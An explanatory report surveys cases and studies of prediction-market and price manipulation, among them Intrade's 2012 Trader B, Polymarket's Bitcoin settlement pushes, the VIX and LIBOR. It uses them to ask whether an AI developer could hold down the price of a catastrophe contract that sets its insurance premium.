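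The main experiment included only markets with at least 10 traders. Because pushes to the price lasted longer in markets with fewer traders, this probably made the average market look more resistant than it was. A catastrophe contract with only a handful of traders would have been excluded.

**Long-dated markets.** The researchers bet only on markets due to settle by the end of 2025, within about two years of the bet, because very distant questions are less typical of other exchanges. They acknowledge that distant questions may be relatively easy to manipulate. A one-year contract on an AI catastrophe would have qualified, but not one covering the next decade, whose price might stay wrong for longer than the results suggest. The researchers also excluded markets that would close within 30 days, so the experiment did not test attempts to move the price just before settlement.

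The pushes also differ in size. Five points was enough to measure but small enough to look plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi doubt that a very large push would last, because traders would not believe it. A fall from 1 cent to half a cent is tiny in cents, but it halves the odds, as a fall from 50 cents to about 33 would. We cannot tell from the experiment whether traders would ignore such a fall because it is only half a cent or react because it halves the odds.

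The researchers think they understated, on balance, how easily someone could manipulate these markets. They bet only once in each market, while a real manipulator could vary the amounts and bet repeatedly to defend the price. They also suggest a manipulator could leave persuasive comments alongside the trades. An AI developer would be well placed to do that, since it publishes much of what outsiders know about its own systems.

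## What did the 2012 Intrade trader and other suspected manipulators achieve?

The researchers who placed random bets in Iowa and on Manifold pushed each price and then mostly left it alone. A developer that wanted a low price all year would have to keep trading against everyone who thought the price should be higher. The best-documented case of such sustained trading in an event market comes from the 2012 US presidential election. One account on Intrade, an exchange in Dublin, built up a huge bet on the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, and kept buying on election night as the results came in against him.

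### The account that lost $6.9 million

In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in Intrade's presidential market, about 287,000 transactions among 6,300 accounts. The data identified accounts by number, not name, so they call the suspected manipulator Trader B. Trader B bought contracts on Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama, which is the same bet when only two candidates can win. This account supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney in the two weeks before the election, and about a quarter over the market's two-year life.

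Intrade required traders to deposit enough cash to cover their worst possible loss, as the exchange does in the running example. Trader B's deposit peaked at $6,882,186. Obama won, and the account lost all of it. The second-largest loser on the exchange lost $149,998.

Intrade's contracts paid $10 each, but the prices below are in cents per dollar of payout. Trader B traded contracts with a combined payout of about $20.6 million, paying roughly 33 cents for each dollar it would have received if Romney had won.

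### How standing orders held the price

At about 3:30 p.m. on Election Day, people watching Intrade noticed that its order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents, roughly ten times the number offered for sale. It also held offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71 cents. These orders tied up only about $200,000.

A large standing buy order holds up the price. While someone is willing to buy at 30 cents, nobody has a reason to sell for less, so the price cannot fall below that until sellers have filled the whole order. The trader who placed it does not need to know when bad news will arrive, and pays only when somebody sells to him.

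Most of the orders eventually traded, so Rothschild and Sethi could confirm from the records that Trader B had placed them. From 7:30 p.m., Obama's price climbed on Betfair, a larger exchange in London, but stayed near 70 cents on Intrade. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to keep it there. A little over $100,000 would have broken through the nearest orders, but traders could not send new money to the exchange at short notice. At 8:05 the gap between the two exchanges' prices exceeded 23 cents, according to *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014).

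Trader B withdrew at about 9 o'clock, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. Intrade's Obama price shot up to Betfair's level. About an hour later Trader B returned, this time supporting a much lower Romney price, and the gap between the two exchanges reopened.

The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' laboratory market mostly accepted other people's offers, so the order book (the list of standing offers) stayed informative. Trader B mostly posted its own offers, and only 27% of its volume came from accepting someone else's. An observer who trusted Intrade's order book that afternoon would have thought many people wanted to buy contracts on a candidate who was about to lose. But the lopsided book also made people suspicious.

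A developer could use the same method by leaving a large offer to sell YES at half a cent. The people who traded against Trader B had at most about $13.7 million at stake. If counter-traders spent that much on YES at half a cent, they would buy about 2.7 billion contracts, and the developer would have to lock up $2.7 billion. If it gave up 4% interest on that money, holding the price would cost it about $120 million on average, a quarter of what it would save on its premium. So the amount staked against Trader B, on the most closely watched political exchange of the time, would not have been enough to make the developer's manipulation unprofitable.

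### Conviction, hedging or manipulation

Rothschild and Sethi dismiss the idea that Trader B was exploiting the price gap between the exchanges. Obama was cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair, so an arbitrageur would have bought Obama on Intrade. They consider three other explanations.

Trader B may simply have believed in Romney's chances. Many traders bet steadily in one direction, with 87% of accounts never switching sides, and surveys have long found that voters overrate the chances of the candidate they support. The price the trader paid is evidence against this explanation. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that in the last two weeks the trader could have bought the same bets on Betfair for 20% to 25% less, a saving of about 7 cents on a price of 30. Someone who believed in Romney would also want to buy cheaply, and would gain nothing from placing large orders that stopped the price from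 falling. But Betfair barred US residents and dealt in pounds, so an American who liked Romney's chances might have found Intrade far easier to use. Rothschild and Sethi do not rule out that the trader was betting on conviction.

The trader could also have been hedging, that is, betting to offset a risk held elsewhere. On Election Day in 2004, misleading exit polls cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush winning from about 55 cents to 30, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 1%. They rose 1.5% once the error became clear. An investor who had bet on falling share prices could have hedged by buying the Republican contract. By 2012 this link between Republican odds and share prices seems to have disappeared. When Obama did badly in the first debate, his price fell from 71 cents to about 66 and S&P futures slipped, although the 2004 pattern implied a rise. On election night the futures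 rose slightly as the networks called the race for Obama. Buying Romney contracts would have been a poor hedge, and pushing up their price would not have lifted the share index. Rothschild and Sethi could not check whether the trader had a stake in some narrower group of shares.

They find it more plausible that the trader wanted Romney to look competitive, so that donors would keep giving and supporters would turn out. The trader's loss came to about a quarter of one percent of the more than $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. They call the evidence inconclusive and do not know who the trader was. They also doubt that the effort helped Romney, because observers compared Intrade's prices with Betfair's and posted pictures of the odd order book on social media the same afternoon.

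Exposure would matter less to a developer. Manipulating a price to impress voters fails if they learn that the price is false, but a premium set by a formula stays the same even if people suspect manipulation, unless somebody has the authority to override the formula.

### Why the two prices stayed apart

On the afternoon of October 3, someone on Betfair was willing to sell Romney at 19.6 cents while someone on Intrade was willing to pay 29.8. A trader who bought on one exchange and sold on the other would have made 10.2 cents per dollar of payout, before costs, whoever won. Such trades, known as arbitrage, should pull the two prices together. Yet the Obama prices on the two exchanges were more than 5 cents apart on 64 of the last 85 days of the campaign.

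Fees were too small to explain the gap. Rothschild and Pennock put fees and lost interest at no more than about 6% of the payout for a small investor, and usually nearer 3%. But an arbitrageur also had to deposit the worst-case loss on both exchanges, 89.8 cents for the October 3 pair, and accept the risk that the pound's value would change or an exchange would fail. Intrade froze all its accounts in March 2013 and did not finish repaying customers until November.

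The profits were also small. Taking every profitable order on a typical day in late autumn would have earned between $1,000 and $5,000. Rothschild and Pennock tried the trade themselves, placing $3,686 in matched bets over eight days. They earned 6.38% in about three months, and the price gap was wider when they finished than when they began. They suspect that the risks deterred small investors and that institutions found the profits too small to pursue.

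They also suggest that Trader B held open the gap between Intrade's and Betfair's prices. That fits election night, but the gap existed before Trader B placed most of the bets. Betfair's price for Obama was higher than Intrade's on all but two days of 2012, whereas Trader B's typical bet was placed only six days before the market settled. In 2008, Betfair's price for Obama was also higher by a similar amount, until the two prices converged in mid-October. Trader B probably widened a gap that already existed, perhaps because the exchanges had different customers.

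Arbitrage would be even less likely to correct the price of a tail contract. Suppose two exchanges list the catastrophe contract, and the developer keeps the price of YES at half a cent on one while it stays at 1 cent on the other. An arbitrageur can buy YES on the first for half a cent and NO on the second for 99 cents. She pays 99.5 cents for a certain $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 0.5%, when she could earn 4% elsewhere. Even if the developer pushed the price to zero, she would earn only about 1%. The October 3 trade offered about 11% in five weeks, yet the 2012 gap lasted for months. Unless the exchanges paid interest on collateral, arbitrageurs would have no reason to close the gap between the two catastrophe prices.

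### Did the market still forecast well?

Rothschild and Sethi report that prediction markets did well in 2012 despite Trader B. The most accurate forecasts averaged prices from several exchanges and corrected for bettors' tendency to overpay for long shots. Averaging dilutes a distortion on any one exchange, so the accuracy of these forecasts does not show that Intrade's own price was right. Intrade had the correct favourite throughout, which is enough for someone who only wants to know the likely winner, but not for a government whose premiums change with each cent of the price.

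Rothschild and Sethi find the markets' general accuracy somewhat puzzling, given how many traders were biased and how unequal their budgets were. One possible explanation, from Kets and colleagues, is that bad forecasters gradually lose money to good ones and so lose their influence on the price. But this requires many similar events, and Rothschild and Sethi point out that each election happens only once.

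Most of the time, a market on a rare catastrophe would shift wealth toward the traders who are wrong. If YES trades too low, the people selling it would gain money and influence over the price until a catastrophe happened.

### Earlier attacks on election markets

Trader B kept buying for days, but a trader who makes one large sale and stops seems to achieve much less. Rhode and Strumpf obtained trade records from TradeSports, Intrade's predecessor, for two sudden falls in the price of a Bush victory in 2004. On October 15, the price dropped from 54 cents to 10 in about three minutes. The exchange attributed the drop to a single investor's sales, and a commentator accused the seller of trying to help the Democratic candidate, John Kerry.

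| | September 13, 2004 | October 15, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the selling | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Amount traded | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Fall in price | 13 cents | 44 cents |
| Time after the selling until the effect was statistically undetectable | About 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Result if the seller had bought back at once | Gain of at most $1,635 | Loss of at least $2,736 |

The *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* both covered the October sale, and Rhode and Strumpf note that a full-page advertisement in the *Journal* would have cost about $200,000. But the exchange had blamed one investor in its statement, so readers may have learned more about the seller than about Bush's chances. A three-minute price drop would help a developer only if the government read the price during that time.

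Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting around Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, bets in these markets totaled $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers printed many bettors' names and stakes.

The researchers found 46 newspaper accusations of manipulation in these markets. Nineteen were about attacks, which are heavy bets meant to move the odds. The other 27 were about wash bets, which two allies make with each other for show, and bluffs, which are offers to bet that the bettor withdraws when someone accepts. These had little or no effect on the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell about 2 cents on the day of an alleged Republican attack and recovered the next day. After an alleged Democratic attack, it rose about 12 cents over two days and was moving back toward its earlier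 range within five. When the researchers added state and city races, the price was still about 5 cents high five days after an alleged Democratic attack, so smaller markets may have been easier to distort.

Suspected manipulators were usually accused of trying to make a favourite look even stronger. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so any manipulation did not inflate their prices in general.

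In 1916, some people accused a financier with no party ties of moving the presidential odds to influence the prices of other assets. Most of the other suspected manipulators had political motives, which are hard to value in dollars. If the accusation was true, the financier had a financial stake outside the market, like a developer's.

Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, report evidence of manipulation in two separate markets on the 1999 state election in Berlin. They argue that, under certain conditions, manipulation weakens the case for using such markets instead of opinion polls.

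### A large bettor who wanted to be right

A trader may also take a large one-sided position because he thinks the market price is wrong. In October 2024, a handful of accounts bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a large exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. Many people suspected that the bets were meant to make Trump look like the likely winner. Polymarket investigated and said that the accounts belonged to one French trader who was betting on his own view of the race. After Trump won, the trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had bet to make money and had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

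Polymarket had a commercial interest in clearing the trader, who also had an interest in clearing himself. But he paid for polls, which someone who only wanted to move the price had no need to do. His trades alone could not have shown whether he was trying to manipulate the price. If Trump had lost, they would have looked much like Trader B's, a very large position in one direction that ended in a very large loss.

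### How much money moves a quoted price?

These episodes provide little evidence of what it costs to move the price in an ordinary market. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimate this cost from 173.7 million trades in 2024 and 2025. For each contract, they fit a straight line relating the net dollars spent on buying in each period to the price change in that period. If $10,000 of net buying usually went with a rise of 2.3 cents, a 5-cent rise would take about $21,700. They leave out periods of unusually large moves, so the line reflects normal trading.

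Moving a contract's price by 5 cents took a median of $21,773 in purchases. The median was $6,800 for contracts on culture, $8,144 for technology, $20,750 for politics and $110,183 for sport. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts for which the researchers could detect a relationship between buying and price. Past buying also often coincided with news that would have raised the price anyway, so a trader buying without such news might need to spend more. Her loss may be smaller than the amount she spends, since she can sell the position again.

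Ibrahim and Zaki then asked whether journalists pick up such moves. They collected 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction-market exchanges and used a language model, checked by two people, to match 918 sentences quoting odds to particular markets. They also identified 44,976 "dislocations", moves of at least 5 cents with unusually one-sided trading. In the three days after a dislocation, articles quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks. The researchers do not claim that the price moves caused the coverage, because the same event could have caused both. They also do not claim that anyone manipulated the markets.

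They divide the cost of a 5-cent move by the chance that an article quotes the market within a week. They split the dislocations into five equal groups by how heavily people had traded the contract before.

| Prior trading in the contract | Median cost of a 5-cent move | Chance of a quotation within a week | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
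| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Middle | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Heaviest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely quote them. These two differences nearly cancel out, so no group of markets is both cheap to move and widely quoted. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the markets exposed to manipulation are the few prominent ones that newsrooms already follow, and that a cost of nearly $1 million is small for a campaign, an industry group or a government with a serious interest in the market price.

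A premium rule would remove this protection. A government that had agreed to base premiums on a particular contract's price would use that price however obscure the market was, so the developer would need to pay only the amounts in the second column of the table. Those amounts do not apply directly to a 1-cent contract, which cannot fall by 5 cents. The researchers also warn that trades may affect prices differently near zero, so dividing their figures by ten would not give the cost of a half-cent move.

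### Judging an episode without the other price

Without random bets, a researcher has to estimate what the price would have been without the attack. For the 2004 cases, Rhode and Strumpf could use the price just before the selling, because everything happened within an hour and little news arrived. Their Wall Street odds are daily at best, so real news had more time to move the price between observations. Rothschild and Sethi could compare Intrade's price with Betfair's and see what happened when Trader B stopped buying. Intrade's price suddenly jumped to Betfair's level, which is the strongest evidence of an effect in any of these episodes, although the jump came just as the polls closed in Colorado, when traders were learning a great deal.

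Obama's victory does not show which probability was right either, because it is consistent with both a 70% and a 90% chance of winning. A year without an AI catastrophe would be even less help in choosing between probabilities of 1% and 0.5%.

Researchers can also study only the attempts that somebody noticed, through signs such as a price plunge within minutes, a lopsided order book or an enormous account. A trader who used many accounts to keep a price a cent or two too low might never have come under suspicion, so the known failures do not show how often manipulation fails.

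A developer would be harder to judge than any of these traders, because it controls much of the news. If it sold YES on the day it published a favourable safety evaluation, the evaluation alone should lower the price somewhat, and outsiders could not tell how much of the fall the sales caused. The motive, at least, is much easier to establish where a contract already ties a payment to a market price.

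## What happened where money already depended on a market price?

Nobody could prove Trader B's motive, because no document tied the account holder's finances to Intrade's price. In other cases, a contract or rule sets a payment directly from a market price, as the premium rule would, so the gain from moving the price can be calculated. The best-measured example is a five-minute bet on Bitcoin.

### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

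On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched an event contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, the result depended on one price reading at the start and one at the end, both from Chainlink, a data service that combines prices from many exchanges. People buy and sell Bitcoin itself on those exchanges, the largest of which is Binance.

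A trader who held the contract could therefore buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to tip the result. Suppose she holds 50,000 "up" contracts, and with ten seconds left Bitcoin is just below its starting price. If she buys enough on Binance to push the price above that level, she collects $50,000 instead of nothing, and can then sell the Bitcoin at a small loss. She distorts the Binance price to benefit her outside stake, the contract, whereas a developer would distort the price of the event contract itself.

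*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a paper from Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for such trades. The prize was small compared with the trading in Bitcoin itself. In the median five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, while Binance handled $3.15 million of Bitcoin. But a manipulator doesn't have to outweigh all of that trading, because Bitcoin typically moved only 0.07% over a window. A late push of a few hundredths of a percent could be enough to change the outcome.

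After the contract launched, the gap between purchases and sales on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window, measured against the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where Polymarket's odds were still close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price move reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. There would be no reason to expect real news about Bitcoin to arrive on Polymarket's schedule, or its effect on the price to fade so quickly.

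To see whether the pushes worked, the researchers selected the 1,613 windows, a tenth of the total, with the most lopsided finish. In these, one-sided trading in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times its usual level earlier in the window. That level was about $18,000 per ten seconds, so a typical push was at least $290,000. Many of the pushes happened at weekends or during Asian trading hours, when it is night in the US. Trading is thinner then, so the same money moves the price further.

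The table shows how often the less likely side won when a push backed it, before and after Polymarket changed how it settled the contract.

| Polymarket's price for the favourite | February–April: with a push | February–April: other windows | August–October: with a push | August–October: other windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70 | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
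| 70–80 | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90 | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100 | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

The bottom row shows that, before the change, a side priced at 90% or higher lost about a third of the time when a push ran against it.

### Who gained, and how firm the numbers are

Because Polymarket's trades are public, the researchers could calculate each account's winnings. They labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the lopsided windows and made at least $2,000 in them in total. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 met both conditions. Together, these accounts made $8.2 million in the lopsided windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the lopsided windows, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

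The rule selects accounts because they won, so some of them may have been lucky or simply good at trading. A later check by the researchers gives an idea of how many. They applied the same rule to the period after the change, measuring the push over the whole last minute, and it still picked out 184 accounts with $1.1 million of gains, although by then there was little sign of manipulation. Those accounts had made even more in ordinary windows. The $8.2 million also covers only the Polymarket side and leaves out whatever the pushes cost on Binance, where traders are anonymous. The Russian technology magazine Хакер, in *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026), stresses that the researchers could not show that the people who traded on Binance were the ones who held the contracts.

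The Bitcoin trades could have been innocent hedging. A market maker that has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it might buy Bitcoin to protect itself and push up the price without intending to manipulate it. The researchers reply that a market maker's exposure builds up through the window, whereas the Bitcoin trades came in one burst at the end. They also argue that once one side is nearly certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, leaving almost nothing to hedge.

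That second argument is weaker for a favourite at 90 cents than for one at 99 cents. By the standard formula for such options, a contract at 90 cents is still about 44% as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as one at even odds, compared with about 7% at 99 cents. The researchers put both in the same row of the table. The timing and what happened when Polymarket changed its rule are better evidence against hedging.

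Other traders reversed part of the price pushes on Binance, and did so quickly compared with the election markets, but the contract had already settled. On Polymarket, market makers protected themselves by withdrawing. In the final seconds of an undecided window, the standing offers near the current price fell by about 64% relative to windows that were already decided. This left the manipulators trading with people who did not know to withdraw.

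### Bots that traded against a manipulator and lost

A case reported by the German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO shows the risk for traders who do step in. Late on a Saturday, when trading was thin, someone bought heavily into a Polymarket contract on the price of XRP, a cryptocurrency. His purchases drove the contract to 70 cents even though XRP had slipped by 0.3%. Trading bots treated the contract as overpriced and sold to him, and he built up 77,000 contracts at an average of 48 cents.

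Two minutes before the deadline, a Binance account reportedly linked to him bought $1 million of XRP, which raised its price by about 0.5%. The contract paid out, and he then sold the XRP. The XRP trades cost him about $6,200, and he gained about $40,000 on the contracts. BTC-ECHO puts his total winnings at $233,000, which is too much for this one manipulation, but he seems to have repeated it several times. Some bots lost their entire balance. This report is second-hand, and the link between the two trading accounts is unproven.

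The bots behaved as theory predicts counter-traders will, but they lost because the manipulator could change the result as well as the price. A developer that sells YES has no comparable way to prevent a catastrophe, apart from being careful. But it may influence whether an incident counts, because someone has to decide whether an AI system caused the damage, and the developer holds many of the records. Counter-traders who worried about that would pay less for YES.

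### What the change of rule did

Independent analysts described the scheme in May 2026, and according to Хакер a Polymarket developer replied only that the team was looking into it. The researchers posted their paper on June 30, Bloomberg reported it in mid-July, and Polymarket announced a new rule on July 30. Under the rule, Polymarket has used an average price instead of a single reading since August 7. For the five-minute contract, the average covered 30 seconds at first and 60 seconds from August 14. Polymarket said it wanted to protect the integrity of trading, and set aside $1 million to reward people who kept offers standing in the affected markets during August.

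With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The right-hand half of the table shows that late bursts of trading no longer helped the side they backed or noticeably moved Bitcoin's price. The 921 accounts that met the paper's definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in the lopsided windows. In the 79 days from August 14, they made $8,000.

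The fall in profits somewhat overstates the effect, since any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse afterwards, and only 323 of the accounts were still trading. The win rates in the table do not have this bias. The researchers also checked whether manipulators had spread their attempts to push the price over the whole minute. A little trading moved earlier, but not in the undecided windows, where it would have been profitable.

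MGR Online, a Thai news site, reports that Kalshi had settled its own Bitcoin contracts on a 60-second average from the start. It adds that averaging makes manipulation more expensive but still possible, since a rich enough group could hold the price for longer. That would matter if a developer's premium depended on the price, because the developer could use a year's savings on the premium to fund a longer manipulation.

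A longer window also helped protect against manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of reading and had been its most heavily traded Bitcoin contract before the five-minute one arrived. Yet the late rise in one-sided trading was only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. In the researchers' model, a push works only if Bitcoin is still close to its starting price near the end, and the price has usually drifted further in a longer window. When informed traders place 40% of the orders in the model, the chance that one last push can still decide the result is 50% after one round of trading, 32% after three, 10% after ten and 1% after thirty.

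The Bitcoin contract pays all or nothing, so most attempts to push the price are wasted. A premium that moves with every cent of the price would lack this protection, because any fall in the price of YES would lower the premium. The Bitcoin comparison fits better if the price only triggers a review.

### The VIX auction

A case similar to the Bitcoin episode had happened earlier in a much larger market. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next 30 days. Cboe, the Chicago exchange that runs it, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Traders can also buy futures and options on the VIX. When these contracts expire, their payout depends on a special VIX value calculated from an auction of S&P 500 options that morning.

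The formula behind the index weights each option by one over the square of its strike, the share-index level at which the option starts to pay. If the strikes are evenly spaced, an option with a strike of 1,000 counts four times as much, per dollar of its price, as one with a strike of 2,000. Low-strike options insure against a crash. They are cheap, and few people trade them. The formula also leaves out all options beyond the first two neighbouring strikes that have no bids, so a single small bid can bring in options that would otherwise be excluded.

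In *Manipulation in the VIX?* (2018), the finance researchers John Griffin and Amin Shams reported that trading jumped at the moment of settlement in the S&P 500 options used to calculate the VIX, most of all in those with the greatest influence on it. Trading in similar options that were not used in the calculation did not jump. The contracts that settled on the VIX were worth several times as much as the options traded in the settlement auction, so a trader with a large VIX position could gain more on it than she lost by overpaying for options.

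Cboe rejected the paper, saying that Griffin and Shams had misunderstood how the two markets fit together. Its explanation was again hedging. An investor whose VIX contract expires loses her protection against market swings, and can replace it by buying the options in the formula, in the same proportions, at the same auction. Griffin and Shams had considered this and argued that the pattern of trading did not fit. They also found no similar jump for a European volatility index whose contracts settle on a half-hour average.

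Economists Atanu Saha, Burton Malkiel and Alex Rinaudo compared the VIX on settlement days with what ordinary market conditions would predict, and found no statistical sign of manipulation. Their test uses the level of the index, so it could miss small distortions that still pay well on a large position. Griffin and Shams had no records showing who placed the orders, whereas the Bitcoin researchers could see who held the winning contracts. Cboe continued to use the auction to settle VIX contracts.

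### LIBOR: quotes instead of trades

In the LIBOR scandal, people distorted an interest rate without having to buy or sell anything. The London Interbank Offered Rate determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks stated the rate at which they thought they could borrow from one another. For the US dollar, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest of the 16 quotes and averaged the rest.

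A bank whose quote stayed among the middle eight could move the average by an eighth of any change it made. If one of its traders held a derivative that paid three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, raising the bank's quote by one hundredth of a percentage point would add about $31,000 to the interest payment, and submitting the higher quote cost nothing. Traders at Barclays and other banks asked the colleagues who supplied the quotes for higher or lower numbers, and some also asked their contacts at rival banks. During the financial crisis, several banks also quoted low rates to avoid looking as if they were struggling to borrow.

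Dropping the extreme quotes was supposed to make manipulation difficult, and it did limit what one bank could do alone. It helped little when several banks skewed their quotes in the same direction, as they did in the crisis, when all of them wanted to look healthy. AI developers answering Trout's proposed survey would similarly share an interest in looking safe.

Barclays paid about $450 million to US and British authorities in 2012, and other banks paid more. Regulators eventually gave up on LIBOR. The panel's last dollar quotes ended in June 2023, and most dollar contracts moved to SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans. The volume of these loans is so large every day that one trader's deals have little effect on the rate. The same reform would be hard to apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no large volume of ordinary transactions from which an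 agency could calculate it.

### A carbon tax tied to the climate

Some proposals would let prices or forecasts guide public policy, and the risk of manipulation has shaped their design. The law professor Shi-Ling Hsu proposed in *A Prediction Market for Climate Outcomes* (2011) that a government charge a carbon tax that would rise or fall each year with measurements such as temperature, sea level and the number of floods and droughts. The government would also auction permits for particular future years, each letting its holder emit a ton of carbon dioxide in that year without paying the tax.

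A permit for 2040 is worth whatever the tax is in 2040, so its price is a forecast of the climate. If people expect a tax of $60 and the permit sells for $40, a buyer expects to gain $20. Polluters have a strong incentive to forecast well, because they will need either permits or the money to pay the tax.

Hsu's arrangement deals with manipulation by keeping the market price out of the tax formula. A coal company that pushed down the price of permits would owe as much tax as before and would let its competitors buy exemptions cheaply. It could still hope that a low price would persuade politicians that the climate was safe, and people suspected Trader B of a similar motive.

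An insurance premium for AI catastrophes cannot copy this, because such catastrophes don't provide a new measurement every year as the climate does. A charge based on actual catastrophes would be zero until the first one, and would then come due when the developer was least able to pay. The charge could instead be based on near-misses and smaller incidents, but developers know about many of those before anyone else and could underreport them.

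### Bank rules triggered by market prices

In *A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions* (2011), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed regulating big banks using the price of credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. If the cost of insuring a bank's debt rose above a set level, the regulator would make the bank issue new shares until the cost fell. If it did not fall in time, the regulator would examine the bank. A sound bank would get government support. If the bank could not cover its debts, a receiver would take it over and wipe out the shareholders.

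A rule that makes a bank issue shares when insurance against its failure becomes expensive is close to the version of the premium rule in which a high price triggers an inspection. It gives people reasons to manipulate the price in both directions. A speculator who had bet on a fall in the bank's share price could buy the insurance to drive up its cost and force a share issue. The bank would want the cost low. To lower it, the bank would need a friendly firm to sell the insurance, because nobody would buy it from the bank itself, which could not pay after failing. Buyers would be less wary of a developer that sold YES on its own catastrophe, because the exchange holds the full payout as collateral.

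The examination limits the damage from a false alarm, since the price alone cannot close a bank. But a price that is too low doesn't trigger an examination, and that is the main concern for an AI premium.

A related idea was a bond that turns into shares when the bank's share price falls below a trigger, so that the bank's debt shrinks in a crisis. Critics objected that bondholders might cause the crisis themselves. For example, a $100 bond might turn into 12 shares if the price touches $9, when the shares are really worth $10. A holder who sells shares until the price reaches $9 ends up with shares worth about $120 once the price recovers, less the effect of the extra shares on the price. Banks have since issued bonds that convert into shares on a large scale, but almost all of them convert when the capital reported in the bank's accounts falls below a set level, or when a regulator decides.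 Manipulation was one of several reasons for avoiding share-price triggers, along with the problem Bond and colleagues raised, that a price which triggers a rescue also reflects the rescue.

### Why a catastrophe premium is a harder case

Bitcoin and S&P 500 options are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, yet at least in the Bitcoin case, someone still found it worthwhile to push the price for a few seconds. The Bitcoin manipulators stood to gain little compared with the size of the market they had to move, but for the developer in the running example, the premium would probably be much larger than the market in the contract.

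The pushes to Bitcoin's price were also brief, and the market had a reliable price to return to because thousands of people were trading Bitcoin on other exchanges at the same time. A catastrophe contract would have no such reference, so a price pushed from 1 cent to half a cent would not look obviously wrong.

Frequent settlement exposed the Bitcoin traders. With 288 windows a day, the researchers had more than 16,000 results to compare after eight weeks. An annual premium produces only one price a year. Even if a developer pushed that price down every time, a regulator might wait decades for enough data to show a pattern, and the developer could always say that its systems had become safer.

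The Bitcoin manipulators also harmed ordinary traders, who lost bets they had almost won. Those traders complained for months, which gave Polymarket a commercial reason to act. When a developer holds YES down, other traders can buy it for less than it is worth, so they have no reason to complain. The government bears the loss, but it does not trade in the market and would discover this only by estimating for itself what the price should have been.

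## Would informed traders correct a price that understates AI catastrophe risk?

A government that based its premium on the price of YES would rely on other traders to notice when YES was too cheap and buy until the price recovered.

### The case that they would

Suppose the developer in the running example offers YES at half a cent. Anyone who thinks the risk is 1% expects to double her money by buying. Normally a buyer would worry that someone selling at such a low price might know something she doesn't. Here she has another explanation, which is that the developer saves $500 million on its premium if the price stays low.

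The trade is also safer than most bets against a distorted price. A buyer of YES can lose only her half cent, whereas an investor who short-sells an overpriced share can lose many times her stake if the price keeps rising. The exchange also already holds the dollar the buyer would win.

Correcting the price would not take an enormous amount of money. If the developer gives up 4% interest on its collateral, $56 million of YES purchases would make its push to lower the price unprofitable, and one French trader staked tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket in 2024. Some buyers might not need to expect a profit. People who worry about AI risk might buy YES to make developers pay a fair premium, and people who would lose money in a catastrophe might buy it as insurance.

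Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and investors in catastrophe bonds could be buyers of this last kind. Catastrophe bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes such bonds for AI and reports that bonds on other disasters usually pay the expected yearly loss plus two to five times that loss. A bond that loses everything in a 1% event would therefore pay 3% to 6% a year. Someone who had taken on this risk could buy YES at half a cent, keep most of the interest and carry almost none of the risk.

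These investors would need one contract to offset each dollar of loss, so the number they bought would depend on how much cover they had sold. AI bonds are only a proposal for now, but the commentary estimates that they could start with up to $500 million of investors' money. Offsetting all of it would take 500 million contracts, which cost $2.5 million at half a cent each. If the bonds grew to $5 billion, the top of the range the commentary suggests for later years, the investors would spend $25 million, still less than half of the $56 million.

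### How much would each trader stake?

A trader who expects to double her money will not stake everything she owns on a bet that she loses 99 times out of 100. The Kelly rule, a standard guide for gamblers and investors, picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If she thinks the chance is *p* and the price is *q*, she should stake

share of wealth = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

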